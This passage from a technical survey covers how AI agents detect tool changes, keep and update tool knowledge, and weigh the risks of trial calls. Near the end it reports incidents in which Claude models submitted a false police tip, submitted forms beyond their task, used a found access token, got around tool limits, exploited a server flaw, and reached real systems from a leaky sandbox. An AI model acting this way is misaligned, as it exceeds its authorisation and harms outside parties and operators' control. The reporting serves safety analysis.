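A model can also write such inputs. GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost member of its family, wrote them from the release note, without access to the program or the hidden inputs. With up to three of these inputs, the check let through 7.0% of wrong repairs. That share rose to 15.7% when the model could also mark inputs for which the old output no longer applied and the check skipped them, because the model had marked many of the inputs that revealed the change.

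The edge input helped less with GPT-5.6-luna's own mistakes. In another experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The table covers programs that ran without an error on the typical input but gave wrong results on the hidden inputs.

| Model that wrote the programs | Wrong programs | Released after typical inputs | Released after adding the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
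| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna made fewer mistakes, but nearly half of them passed the stronger check. That share is uncertain because the model's 23 wrong programs involve only nine of the documented changes. If stronger models generally make subtler mistakes, testing one edge input will become less adequate as models improve.

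The method suits libraries better than web APIs, and the team makes no claim about web APIs. When a change is unannounced, there is no release note to help choose an edge input. The old version of a web API may also be gone, leaving only previously saved outputs for comparison.

### Detection without recovery

A check can expose a wrong result without helping the agent find the right one. SilentGuard prevented nearly all wrong counts in the catalog but produced almost no correct ones, because the tool could not return them. The contracts in *Outcome Monitors* caught about four fifths of ToolMaze's faults, but agents completed only 28.1% of the tasks.

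Unaided agents can also detect a possible problem but fail to fix it. Li examined 94 runs that ended with an empty result because the agent had used a word the service did not recognise. In 11 of them the agent tried other words, but none worked. One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 records, so its attempted fix caused a new silent failure.

Sending every call twice works if the fault is temporary. On ToolMaze's one-time faults, this succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It didn't help with the catalog's lasting faults, and it repeated bookings, payments and messages.

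Dip and colleagues also tried automatic repair, in which the harness calculates the count by another route. On the faults it was designed for, it gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks without a model. Automatic repair returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, 49 of which it labelled as verified. SilentGuard returned fewer of both, with 41 correct and 53 wrong.

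Which method is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Dip and colleagues score each method as

correct − λ × wrong

where λ is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. On the original faults, SilentGuard beats automatic repair only if λ is above 43.6. On the new ones, it does so from about 0.8. An operator who does not know which faults to expect therefore has good reason to prefer abstention.

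### Changes that pass the checks

Each kind of check has different blind spots, as further invented changes to `search_reports` show.

| Change or fault | Count identity | Stored count | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool filters by the date of the last edit instead of publication | Misses it, because 250 + 650 is still 900 | Catches it if the stored count changes | Catches it if the counts differ clearly |
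| The tool ignores the date only for Spanish reports | Catches it if the request covers affected reports | Misses it unless a stored query covers them | Catches it if the difference is large enough |
| The tool has ignored the date since its first release | Catches it | Misses it, because the record contains the same error | Catches it |
| Both databases import wrong dates from the same supplier | Misses it | Catches it if the error is recent | Misses it |

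The first row has a parallel in Dip and colleagues' experiments. One fault made the server match word stems instead of exact words. The counts still satisfied the identity, so the check flagged none of 36 tasks, and 32 of the released counts were wrong. The team also built a server that adjusted its answers to satisfy the identity, and the check caught only 2.8% of its wrong counts.

Fixed test inputs leave gaps of the second kind. For its test tasks, *Accepted but Wrong* added 297 wrong programs that matched the old output on typical inputs. Of these, 31 passed the edge input and 24 passed GPT-5.6-luna's inputs, but only ten passed both, so one set of test inputs can catch errors that another misses. Many of the surviving programs had a slightly wrong limit or failed in a part of the changed range that the edge input did not reach.

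Some failures occur before the tool receives a request. Li asked models to find certified pre-owned cars with a tool whose description mentioned only "used or new". In all 23 attempts, they searched for "used" and received ordinary used cars. The tool's response matched the models' request, so a check comparing the two would miss the error. When Li listed every accepted value in the schema, the models stopped making this substitution.

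## Keeping tool knowledge across tasks and updating it when tools change

Li's corrected schema helped in every later search because it stayed in the prompt. An agent's own discoveries also need to be saved, or the agent will have to make them again in the next task. Developers can store them in the model's weights, in notes added to the prompt, or in skills, which are written procedures for a kind of task. A skill for the invented shop might read: "To refund an order, find it with `list_orders`, check it with `get_order`, then call `issue_refund`."

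| Place | Cost of writing | Cost of reading | Cost of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Collecting examples and fine-tuning | No space in the prompt | Fine-tuning again, with no simple way to remove one fact |
| Notes | A few model calls per task | Space in every prompt, or a search for relevant notes | Editing or deleting a note |
| Skills | Many model calls to turn trajectories into procedures | A search, plus space in the prompt | Finding every skill that uses the tool, then editing the affected steps |

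I-PTC's corrections, Lightweight Tool Probing's stored responses and ToolEVO's updated descriptions all count as notes here.

### Forgetting in the weights

Wang and colleagues, who developed STE, tested what happens when a model learns tools in stages. They randomly split their 50 APIs into four batches and fine-tuned a Llama model on one batch after another. In a second run, each round also replayed 10% of the examples for every earlier API, or about 14 per API. The table shows the share of correct calls without and with replay.

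| Training so far | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 80.6% | | | |
| Batches 1–2 | 1.7% / 76.1% | 87.7% / 84.1% | | |
| Batches 1–3 | 0.0% / 70.6% | 56.9% / 84.1% | 68.9% / 65.6% | |
| Batches 1–4 | 0.0% / 65.0% | 38.5% / 88.7% | 25.0% / 66.1% | 71.8% / 70.3% |
| All tools at once | 73.3% | 87.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Without replay, one more round of training erased almost everything the model had learned about the first batch. After four rounds, it made correct calls for 34.7% of all questions, compared with 72.8% with replay and 74.1% after training on all the tools at once. Replay protected the oldest batch less well; the model's score on that batch fell in every round and ended eight points below its score after training on all the tools at once.

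The tools never changed in this experiment. If the shop renames `user_id`, replaying old examples would train the model on the old name again, so developers would first have to find and rewrite those examples. Wang and colleagues call unlearning outdated tools an open problem. They suggest that ToolkenGPT, an earlier method that adds a separately trained vocabulary item for each tool, could make unlearning easier.

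### Lessons from successes and failures

Notes are easier to correct than weights. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a November study, tested whether notes from successes and notes from failures help in different ways. Its method, DualPM, works through a stream of tasks in blocks of 20:

1. The agent attempts all the tasks in a block with the same notes.
2. A model reads each trajectory, without the correct answers, and drafts up to two lessons from what worked and two from what did not. A failed task can still provide a success lesson.
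3. The model merges the drafts into two lists of at most ten lessons each, and can revise or delete old lessons.
4. The agent receives both lists, about 10,000 tokens at most, with every task in the next block.

The study tested GPT-5.5 on four streams of 200 tasks. Most tasks needed at least three different tool calls, and the agent had to search for the right tools among hundreds.

| Notes in the prompt | Required calls made | Share of calls that were right | Turns per task | Correct answers |
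|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Failure lessons | 71.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Success lessons | 70.5% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 72.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it finish with fewer wasted calls. All three kinds of notes led to significantly more correct answers than no notes, but the differences among the three could be due to chance.

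One task asked for a fact about the number 42, links to resources on diversity, and an example of the word "excellent" in use. Without notes, the agent searched for tools once, found only a dictionary, and invented plausible links. With both kinds of notes, it searched separately for each part and found all three tools.

Lessons like this are about how to search, and they apply to many tools. When the researchers gave agents the finished notes from a user whose tasks were mostly different, the share of correct answers rose from 72.0% to 75.0%. With continued updates to those notes, it reached 78.5%, about the same as with notes built from scratch.

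The study did not test changed tools. If a tool change made a lesson false, the lesson would stay in DualPM's prompt at least until the end of the block, and longer if no trajectory contradicted it. A system can also retrieve only some of its notes for each task. *ToolMem* (2025), which stores notes about what tools can do, got its best results when it retrieved 12 notes from each category.

### Stored sequences of tools

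Notes can also record which tool usually follows which. ToolNet and H-EPM learn these sequences from successful trajectories and use them to suggest the next tool. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) tested both methods with nine open models on two benchmarks in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*.

H-EPM did significantly better than no memory in 4 of 18 comparisons, and ToolNet did so in none. On one of the benchmarks, H-EPM needed 2.7 times as many model calls. Written advice based on the same experience did significantly better than no memory in nine comparisons and worse in one, with almost no extra model calls.

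H-EPM's tool suggestions contributed little. With Mistral-Small-3.2, the full method raised the score from 0.545 to 0.603, but the score was still 0.602 when the researchers removed only the suggestions. An instruction to try the available tools before giving up, without any memory, produced 0.594. When the researchers always supplied the correct next tool, the score reached only 0.682, and agents still gave up without making a call, called tools too early or used the wrong arguments.

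In one task, the agent needed the date of a holiday before it could continue. The written advice suggested looking it up, but the stored sequences never did. If a tool were renamed, such advice would probably also remain more useful than a sequence of tool names, although Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

### Notes kept with the tool

In all these methods, the agent keeps the notes. *ToolAtlas* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Play2Prompt's) instead stores the memory with the tool, so that different agents can share it. The paper reports higher success on MCP benchmarks, both in one attempt and within four, without retraining the agents or exploring during tasks.

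Sharing tool notes could make them easier to correct, since one edit would reach every agent that uses the tool, but a mistake would spread just as widely. The same note may also not suit every agent, as Lu and colleagues found for tool descriptions.

### Checking the assumptions behind a skill

After a tool changes, stored knowledge about it can be worse than having none, as Xu and colleagues found in tests with changed calendar, task and mail services. A skill library can spread the problem because many skills may use the same tool.

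In May, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, proposed treating a skill as a set of assumptions that software can check. Only assumptions the skill relies on matter. A new version of a package may break a skill that installs the old one, but makes no difference if the skill mentions the version only in a comment. Their system, SkillGuard, works as follows:

1. Ordinary code finds URLs, version numbers, API paths and similar details in the skill.
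2. A language model decides whether the skill depends on each detail or only mentions it. It also adds assumptions that the code missed, such as the format of a response.
3. The software compares the details that matter with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as package registries.
4. If an assumption fails, a model receives the affected passage and the evidence, and repairs the skill.

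The team's benchmark, DriftBench, has 880 test cases based on skills for programming. A language model invented the change in 174 cases, and another 107 contain real changes from package registries and release notes. The remaining 599 are controls, in which the skill stays valid even if some of its text or values change.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6%. It detected between 24% and 76% of known changes, depending on which of five language models it used. A simpler program that tested every value it found, whether or not the skill relied on it, detected 30% of the changes and had a false-alarm rate of 40%.

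Those detection rates come from tests in which SkillGuard received the old and new values. It was also tested without them on 49 real skills, 22 of which were outdated according to labels fixed in advance. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22, and missed the other 10. A later check found that the remaining two flagged skills had also changed.

Models repaired outdated skills much more often when they were told what had changed. A model told only that a skill was outdated repaired 10% of cases in one round. It repaired 60% when given a plain description of the change and 78% when given the failed assumption reported by SkillGuard, though the difference between 60% and 78% could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which does not prove that the skill worked.

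With the best model, SkillGuard detected every changed URL and version number but only 60–67% of changed settings, schemas and deprecated functions. It repaired none of the three authentication changes, which required new steps instead of a new value. It would also miss the shop's new meaning of "confirmed", because no value in the skill or the documentation changes.

### Δτ-Bench

DriftBench tests whether a system can find an outdated skill. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can keep completing tasks as a large collection of tools repeatedly changes.

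The benchmark has 1,588 tasks, 1,191 for learning and 397 for testing. They cover 42 domains, such as booking artists and servicing farm equipment. Each domain has working tools and a database, and a language model plays a user who reveals details gradually. A typical task takes about five calls with the original tools.

The researchers made six successive versions of the tools by applying three kinds of change:

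- **Renaming.** A tool or parameter gets a new name, or a tool gets an extra parameter or a different format.
- **Splitting.** Several tools together replace one.
- **Merging.** One tool combines several that a task used in succession.

The first version has 892 tools. The second adds 110, retires 161 and modifies 176. Sometimes the old tools stay available beside the new ones, and sometimes they disappear. A program checks that agents can still reach every original function. Some descriptions are deliberately incomplete or outdated, but the schemas are correct.

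An agent succeeds if the final database contains every change the task requires. Extra changes don't count against it, so an agent that refunds the right order and also cancels another one would pass.

The best system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, succeeded on 42.3% of tasks. GPT-5.5 without Codex reached 31.7%, so Codex made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 41.7%, and the other six models scored between 27.0% and 33.3%. The evaluation did not include the strongest models of 2026.

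These scores mostly reflect the difficulty of using a large, confusing catalog, since the agents in this comparison had no stored skills that could become outdated. Codex found 90% of the tools it needed, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often when it was given only the relevant current tools. Also giving it the right sequence of tools did not improve results further, which suggests that planning was not the main obstacle.

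### Measuring adaptation to shorter and longer paths

An old procedure can keep working after a better one appears, and the success rate alone would not reveal the missed opportunity. Qiao and colleagues therefore calculate the shortest known solution to each task in each version and give the agent the credit

S · min(W/Ŵ, 1)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, W is the number of calls in the shortest solution and Ŵ is the number the agent made. Two measures use this credit:

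- **Improvement Discovery Rate (IDR)** is the average credit on tasks whose shortest solution has become shorter since the previous version.
- **Degradation Adaptation Rate (DAR)** is the average credit on tasks whose shortest solution has become longer.

A second form of each measure replaces the number of calls with an estimate of their cost.

Suppose a refund in the shop takes three calls. The next version adds a merged tool, `refund_order`, and keeps the old ones. An agent that follows its old skill still succeeds with three calls, but the shortest solution now takes one, so the agent's run contributes 1/3 to the IDR. A later version removes `refund_order` and splits the process into four calls. An agent that succeeds with five calls contributes 4/5 to the DAR, and one that keeps calling `refund_order` until it gives up contributes 0.

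Neither measure takes into account what the agent did in the previous version. An agent without memory gets full credit if it happens to choose the shortest path, and a generally weak agent scores badly on both. The useful comparison is therefore between agents with and without stored skills in the same version.

### Skills that stop helping

Qiao and colleagues made this comparison for four methods that learn skills automatically, all with DeepSeek-V3.2. In the first version, agents using any of the four methods succeeded more often and found shorter solutions than agents without skills. But in the third and fifth versions, agents using one of the methods, AutoSkill, succeeded less often than agents without skills. On tasks that had become longer in the third version, agents using AutoSkill or another of the methods, EvoSkill, had a DAR of 0, compared with 11.1% for agents without skills.

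SkillOpt kept the highest success rate of the four methods in all six versions, so early gains do not always disappear. But it did not consistently lead on IDR or DAR. It also used about three million tokens per task to write and improve its skills, two to three times as many as the other methods.

### ProEvolve's added and removed tools

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether experience remains useful. Its system, ProEvolve, represents a set of tools and the data they use as a graph, so that a change to one part carries over to everything connected to it. Each sequence of versions starts from an online shop with 51 tools, first adds a function, such as paying in installments, then adds shortcuts, and finally removes tools. The benchmark has 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and a smaller set for an airline.

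Some agents received the full record of earlier interactions, and others received a summary. The table shows the average share of steps completed in the shop after tools were removed.

| Model | No memory | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 41% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 36% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% | 37% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 38% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 33% | 44% |

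Li and colleagues conclude that experience can become outdated and misleading. Their data only weakly supports this, because adding memory also raised some scores and lowered others, by up to 18 points, in the original shop, before any tool had changed.

Even without memory, GPT-5 made 20.6 calls per task after the removals, up from 8.1 with the original tools, and its success fell. The researchers attribute this to repeated attempts to use removed tools. Each version has its own tasks, so the tasks may also explain some of the differences between versions.

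### How STEWARD tracks dependencies

Qiao and colleagues built STEWARD to avoid relearning skills that a change has not affected. It stores plans for whole tasks, reusable operations within those plans, and instructions for individual tools. Every operation lists the tools it requires. When the tools change, STEWARD updates its library in four steps:

1. The software compares the listed tools with the new catalog.
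2. An operation stays active only if all its tools still exist. Otherwise STEWARD marks it as inactive and records which tools are missing.
3. A model reads new successful trajectories and adds or edits skills for operations and tools. The plans stay the same.
4. If a missing tool returns, the old skill can become active again.

If the shop removes `issue_refund`, STEWARD would deactivate the operation for refunds but keep the one for finding orders. However, STEWARD checks only whether a tool exists, so if `list_orders` keeps its name but its `user_id` parameter becomes `customer_id`, the skill stays active until a new trajectory leads to a correction. Storing each tool's schema with the skill would let STEWARD detect the renamed parameter.

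STEWARD also searches for more tools and skills during a task. Searching for tools alone raised success by 8.7 points, while searching for skills alone hardly helped. Searching for both worked best, since instructions are of little use if the agent cannot access the tools they describe.

STEWARD averaged 39.0% success across the six versions, compared with 36.4% for SkillOpt. These figures are for DeepSeek-V3.2, so they are not directly comparable with Codex's 42.3%. On average, STEWARD beat the best of the four other methods by 4.0 points on the IDR and 5.3 on the DAR, measured in calls. From the second version on, the other methods used 1.2 to 5.5 times as many tokens as STEWARD to maintain their skills.

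### Updating compared with rebuilding

In another experiment, Qiao and colleagues started with the same skill library and then froze it, rebuilt it for every new version, or updated it.

| Model | Treatment of the library | Success | Maintenance tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Frozen | 33.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rebuilt | 34.6% | 1.27 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Updated | 36.8% | 0.77 million |
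| GPT-5.5 | Frozen | 39.6% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Rebuilt | 39.0% | 1.45 million |
| GPT-5.5 | Updated | 40.8% | 1.01 million |

Updating skills worked better than rebuilding them and used 30–40% fewer tokens. Rebuilding discards skills that still work, and the new trajectories may not cover everything the old skills did. Rebuilding makes more sense if most of the tools have changed, or if nobody recorded which skills depend on which tools.

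The frozen library did surprisingly well. With GPT-5.5, updating the library gained only 1.2 points over freezing it, or about five of the 397 test tasks, and used a million tokens per task. But the changes in Δτ-Bench preserve what the tools can do, and agents have access to the current schemas. If the meaning of "confirmed" changed, a frozen note saying it means paid would keep misleading an agent.

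### When to explore a tool again

Exploring a tool again is worthwhile if it prevents enough failures to cover its cost:

q · n · d · L > C

q is the probability that the tool has changed in a way that matters, n is the number of times the agent will use it before the next change, and d is the extra failure rate that outdated knowledge would cause. L is the cost of a failure, and C is the cost of exploring the tool and correcting the stored knowledge.

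Suppose an agent will call `create_order` 500 times, an outdated note would raise the failure rate by four percentage points, and each failure costs $5. If the tool has changed, relying on the note will cost $100, so spending $10 on exploration is worthwhile if the probability of a change is above 10%. For only 20 calls, relying on an outdated note would cost $4, so exploration isn't worth $10 even if the tool has certainly changed.

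Regularly exploring every tool again would waste most of the effort, since most of the servers that Bharti tracked did not change. A new schema, a failed check or a sudden rise in errors suggests that a particular tool has changed, so the agent can examine that one. The effort also depends on the method, since STE can make far more calls per tool than DRAFT. If an error message contains the new parameter's name, the agent can correct its note without exploring the tool again.

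Adding a tool causes no errors, so an agent that explores only after failures may never try a useful new one. A notice that the tool list has changed could prompt the agent to test an addition such as `refund_order`. If `refund_order` replaced three calls with one, it would save 1,000 calls over 500 refunds. That saving would justify even STE's maximum of 240 trial calls, provided those calls did no harm.

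## Trial calls that have side effects

An agent explores a tool because it doesn't know what the tool will do, so it also doesn't know what harm a call might cause. The harm comes from side effects, which are changes a call makes besides returning a response. For example, if an agent calls `create_order` only to find out which dates it accepts and the call succeeds, the shop is left with an order that nobody wanted.

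Some of the most informative probes are also the most dangerous. If an agent tests a supposed limit of 40 boxes by ordering 41 and the limit does not exist, the shop ships 41 boxes. Leaving out an optional field can be just as risky. In Kim and Kang's GitHub example, a request that omitted `private` created a public repository in one version, so a test with real code could have made that code public.

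### Four classes of call

*HTTP Semantics*, the 2022 standard for web requests, defines two properties that help sort calls by risk. A method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. An example is `GET`, which fetches a page or a record. A method is idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect on the server as one. `PUT`, which stores a record at a given address, and `DELETE` are idempotent, but `POST`, which often creates something new, is not.

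These definitions cover repetition but not reversal, so an exploring agent needs two more classes.

| Class | Example in the shop | HTTP term | Main risk of a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | `get_order` returns an order's status | Safe and idempotent | Fees, load on the server, exposure of private data |
| Repeatable without further effect | Setting an order's delivery date to 3 April | Idempotent | The first call overwrites the right date |
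| Reversible | Placing an order that the shop can cancel within an hour | None | The cancellation fails or comes too late |
| Irreversible | Sending the customer an email | None | The customer reads it |

The classes can overlap. Deleting a customer's account twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the first deletion may be permanent. A single tool can also belong to several classes, depending on its arguments. A database tool that accepts any query can read a table or erase it.

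Servers do not always follow the definitions. The standard warns about web addresses such as `page?do=delete`, where a `GET` request could delete the page. Programs that follow every link, for example to build a search index, would then delete pages by accident, and an exploring agent could do the same.

### MCP's hints about side effects

An agent that uses MCP normally can't see which HTTP methods a tool relies on. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool instead. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the hints' defaults and gives examples of how the agent's software can use them.

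| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside systems | True | Treat its output as untrusted |

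By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. But many developers leave the annotations out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

None of the hints marks an action as irreversible. Placing an order or sending an email adds something without destroying anything, so a developer could correctly set `destructiveHint` to false for both. Software that requires confirmation only for destructive calls would then let an exploring agent send any number of emails.

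The protocol requires clients to treat all hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because the server supplies the hints. The developer of a malicious server can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files. The reference for MCP's C# toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

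Hints from an honest developer can also be wrong, because they can become outdated like the rest of the tool's documentation. An agent that explores a tool because its description may be wrong should not rely on that description to keep the exploration safe. The Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxing where a guarantee is necessary. A database account without write permission is another such control, because it blocks changes regardless of the hint.

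### When a probe is worth the risk

A probe is worthwhile if the information it provides is worth more than the call and the expected harm:

V > c + p · L

V is the value of the information, c is the cost of the call, p is the probability of harm and L is the loss if harm occurs.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to know what `issue_refund` does when a call omits the amount. The agent will use the tool 1,000 times, and a wrong belief would raise the failure rate by four percentage points. That is 40 extra failures at $5 each, so a trial call that settles the question is worth up to $200. The call costs $1, but it has a 1% chance of refunding every past order of a large customer, a loss of $50,000. The expected loss from that risk is $500, which is more than the call is worth.

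The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000 = $500, so the agent should not make the call. The call would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below $199/$50,000, or about 0.4%.

A sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop that the operator can reset, changes whether the trial call is worth making. Suppose the call costs $20 in the sandbox, including setup, and has a 0.01% chance of reaching the real shop by accident. The information is worth only $160 because the copy may not behave exactly like the real shop.

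| Where the agent makes the call | Value of the information | Cost | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live shop, 1% chance of harm | $200 | $1 | $500 | −$301 |
| Live shop, 0.1% chance of harm | $200 | $1 | $50 | $149 |
| Sandbox, 0.01% chance of harm | $160 | $20 | $5 | $135 |

The probability p is the hardest number to estimate, because an agent that knew it would already know a lot about the tool. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 0.4% would take about 750 harmless calls in a row, each carrying the same risk. Operators should assume that p is high unless they can justify a lower estimate.

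Small risks also add up over repeated trials. STE runs 60 trials on each tool. If each trial had a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful trial would be about 45%.

The loss L has to include harm to other people, such as the customer who receives a puzzling email. Even then, the average loss is a poor guide when a call could bankrupt the operator, and it seems better to prohibit such calls outright.

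Before making any trial calls, an agent can learn from calls it has to make anyway. If a customer has asked for a refund, the agent can read the order before and after issuing it and record what changed. This takes two extra read-only calls and avoids issuing a refund just to test the tool.

### Sandboxes

Lightweight Tool Probing started each probing episode in a fresh sandbox. BRIA, which investigates candidate tools in separate branches, allows only read-only tools there. For their tests with real MCP servers, Mazhar and colleagues kept only the 232 read-only tools. They suggest sandboxes or rollback as ways to include tools that place orders or make other changes, and recommend access control and human oversight for any tool with side effects. Limiting trials to read-only tools makes exploration much safer, but the agent then learns nothing about the tools whose misuse would do the most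 harm.

An agent learns the right lessons from a sandbox only if the sandbox matches the real tool. A shop's sandbox, for example, might run a newer version of the software, contain only ten customers, or replace the payment company with a program that approves every card. An agent that practices with that program could wrongly learn that payments never fail.

Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to be careful, so the operator has to verify the isolation independently.

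### Dry runs

In a dry run, the server checks a call without carrying it out. Amazon's EC2, a service for renting computers, has a `DryRun` parameter that makes it report whether the caller has permission. If the caller does, EC2 returns an error named `DryRunOperation`, which an agent could mistake for a failure. The response doesn't show what the real call would do.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can put a request through its normal checks and fill in default values without saving the result. An agent could use this to learn which defaults apply when it omits a field.

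An agent should never assume that a tool has a dry-run option. Many public APIs ignore misnamed filters, and if the shop's API ignores unknown parameters in the same way, calling `create_order` with an invented `dry_run = true` would place a real order.

### Simulated tools

A language model can also simulate a tool. Ruan and colleagues introduced this technique in 2023 with ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to generate tools' responses so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour in agents. Their benchmark had 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools, such as banking and email, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be realistic. The models used in the study are now old, but the human review shows how often a simulation or its automatic grading can be wrong.

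Gecko, a 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues, uses fixed rules and a language model to check a call's name and arguments and generate a plausible response, so an agent can correct the call before sending it to the real tool. Mao and colleagues adapted Gecko as a baseline for BFCL. Lightweight Tool Probing, which uses real responses from a sandbox, completed more tasks with fewer tokens than this baseline. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the real responses alone.

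A simulator can teach an agent behaviour that the real tool lacks:

1. The agent sends `create_order` with the date "2027-04-03" to the simulator.
2. The simulating model has the shop's documentation, which specifies no date format. This format is common in its training data, so it returns a successful order.
3. The agent records that `create_order` accepts dates in this form.
4. The real shop accepts only dd/mm/yyyy and rejects the agent's next order.

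The simulator works from the documentation (P_c in the notation of Chen, Zhang and colleagues) and never calls the real tools (P_s). It would give the same answer whichever format the shop required, so the expected information gain about the format is zero. It would also keep returning "confirmed" for paid orders after the shop had changed the word's meaning.

Real responses contributed more to STE's results than any other part of its exploration. Simulation is more useful for checking a plan than for learning a tool. A simulator can show an agent that its next call would delete the wrong folder, because the documentation is enough to predict that. Recorded responses from the real tool can make a simulator more accurate, but any behaviour missing from the recordings remains a guess.

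### Undoing a call

GoEX, a system that Patil and colleagues described in 2024, carries out a language model's actions and lets a person judge the results afterwards. If the person rejects a result, the system reverses the action, for example by deleting a chat message it posted. For databases, it can use transactions, which hold a group of changes until someone commits or discards them. When an action can't be reversed, GoEX limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access. The paper mainly presents a design, so it gives little evidence of how often reversal works.

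Reversing a trial call often requires another call to an unfamiliar tool. The shop's `cancel_order` might charge a fee or fail once the warehouse has packed the goods. An agent can reduce this risk by first testing cancellation on the cheapest possible order. Even a successful reversal restores only the records, and can't help if a colleague has already read a message or someone has copied private code from a public repository.

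### Idempotency keys

Some APIs make it safe to repeat an order after a timeout by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the client attaches to a request. The server stores its response under the key. If the client repeats the request with the same key, the server returns the stored response instead of placing a second order.

An idempotency key makes retries safer but doesn't protect against a harmful first call. Each new probe also needs a new key, so ten tests of different date formats could still place ten orders. If the agent reuses a key, some servers reject the request. Others may return the earlier success without checking the new date, and the agent would then conclude that the shop accepts the new format.

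### Human approval

Under the MCP standard, a human "SHOULD always" be in the loop for tool calls (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Human approval works well when the person can predict what a call will do, but with a poorly documented tool, the person may know no more than the agent.

Asking a person to approve each call also produces many requests. STE's 3,000 trials on 50 tools would require at least 3,000 approval dialogs, and few people would read them all carefully. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes. It also reports finding no MCP client that displayed a tool's hints in the approval dialog.

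An operator could instead approve a limited experiment in advance, such as five orders of at most $1 each on a test account. Software can enforce those limits on every call, so the operator has to decide only once.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected live web pages and carry them out. On the police site, it filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

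The site recorded the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later.

The procedure closely resembles STE's practice with invented requests, but STE mostly used APIs that look up information, while a random web page may contain any kind of form. Better documentation would probably not have prevented the tip, because a police tip form's purpose is clear. The model needed a rule against submitting invented information, or software that blocked live submissions.

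The decision rule leads to the same conclusion, because one more example task is worth very little, while a false tip can waste investigators' time and distress a victim's family.

### Anthropic's other cases

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). The company sorts the cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or fee, and using URL shorteners to get around a tool's limits. It judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

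Anthropic attributes most of these cases, which were not exploration, to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, describes the cases in more detail.

| Case | What the model did | Exploration? |
|---|---|---|
| Police tip | Invented a task for a random page and carried it out | Yes |
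| Government forms | Submitted them instead of stopping before submission | No, it went beyond its task |
| University server | Obtained a server script's code, then used a flaw to run a calculation | Partly, because it studied an unfamiliar system, but only to finish its task |
| Local government maps | Found an access token in the site's settings and queried the server directly | No, it worked around a restriction |
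| URL shorteners | Shortened long addresses that its web tool would not accept | No, it worked around a restriction |

In the university case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a public scientific tool it needed for an analysis. Instead of just reading the error message and correcting its call, the model sent input that made the server run the model's own commands. This was an attack, even though the model was only trying to complete the analysis.

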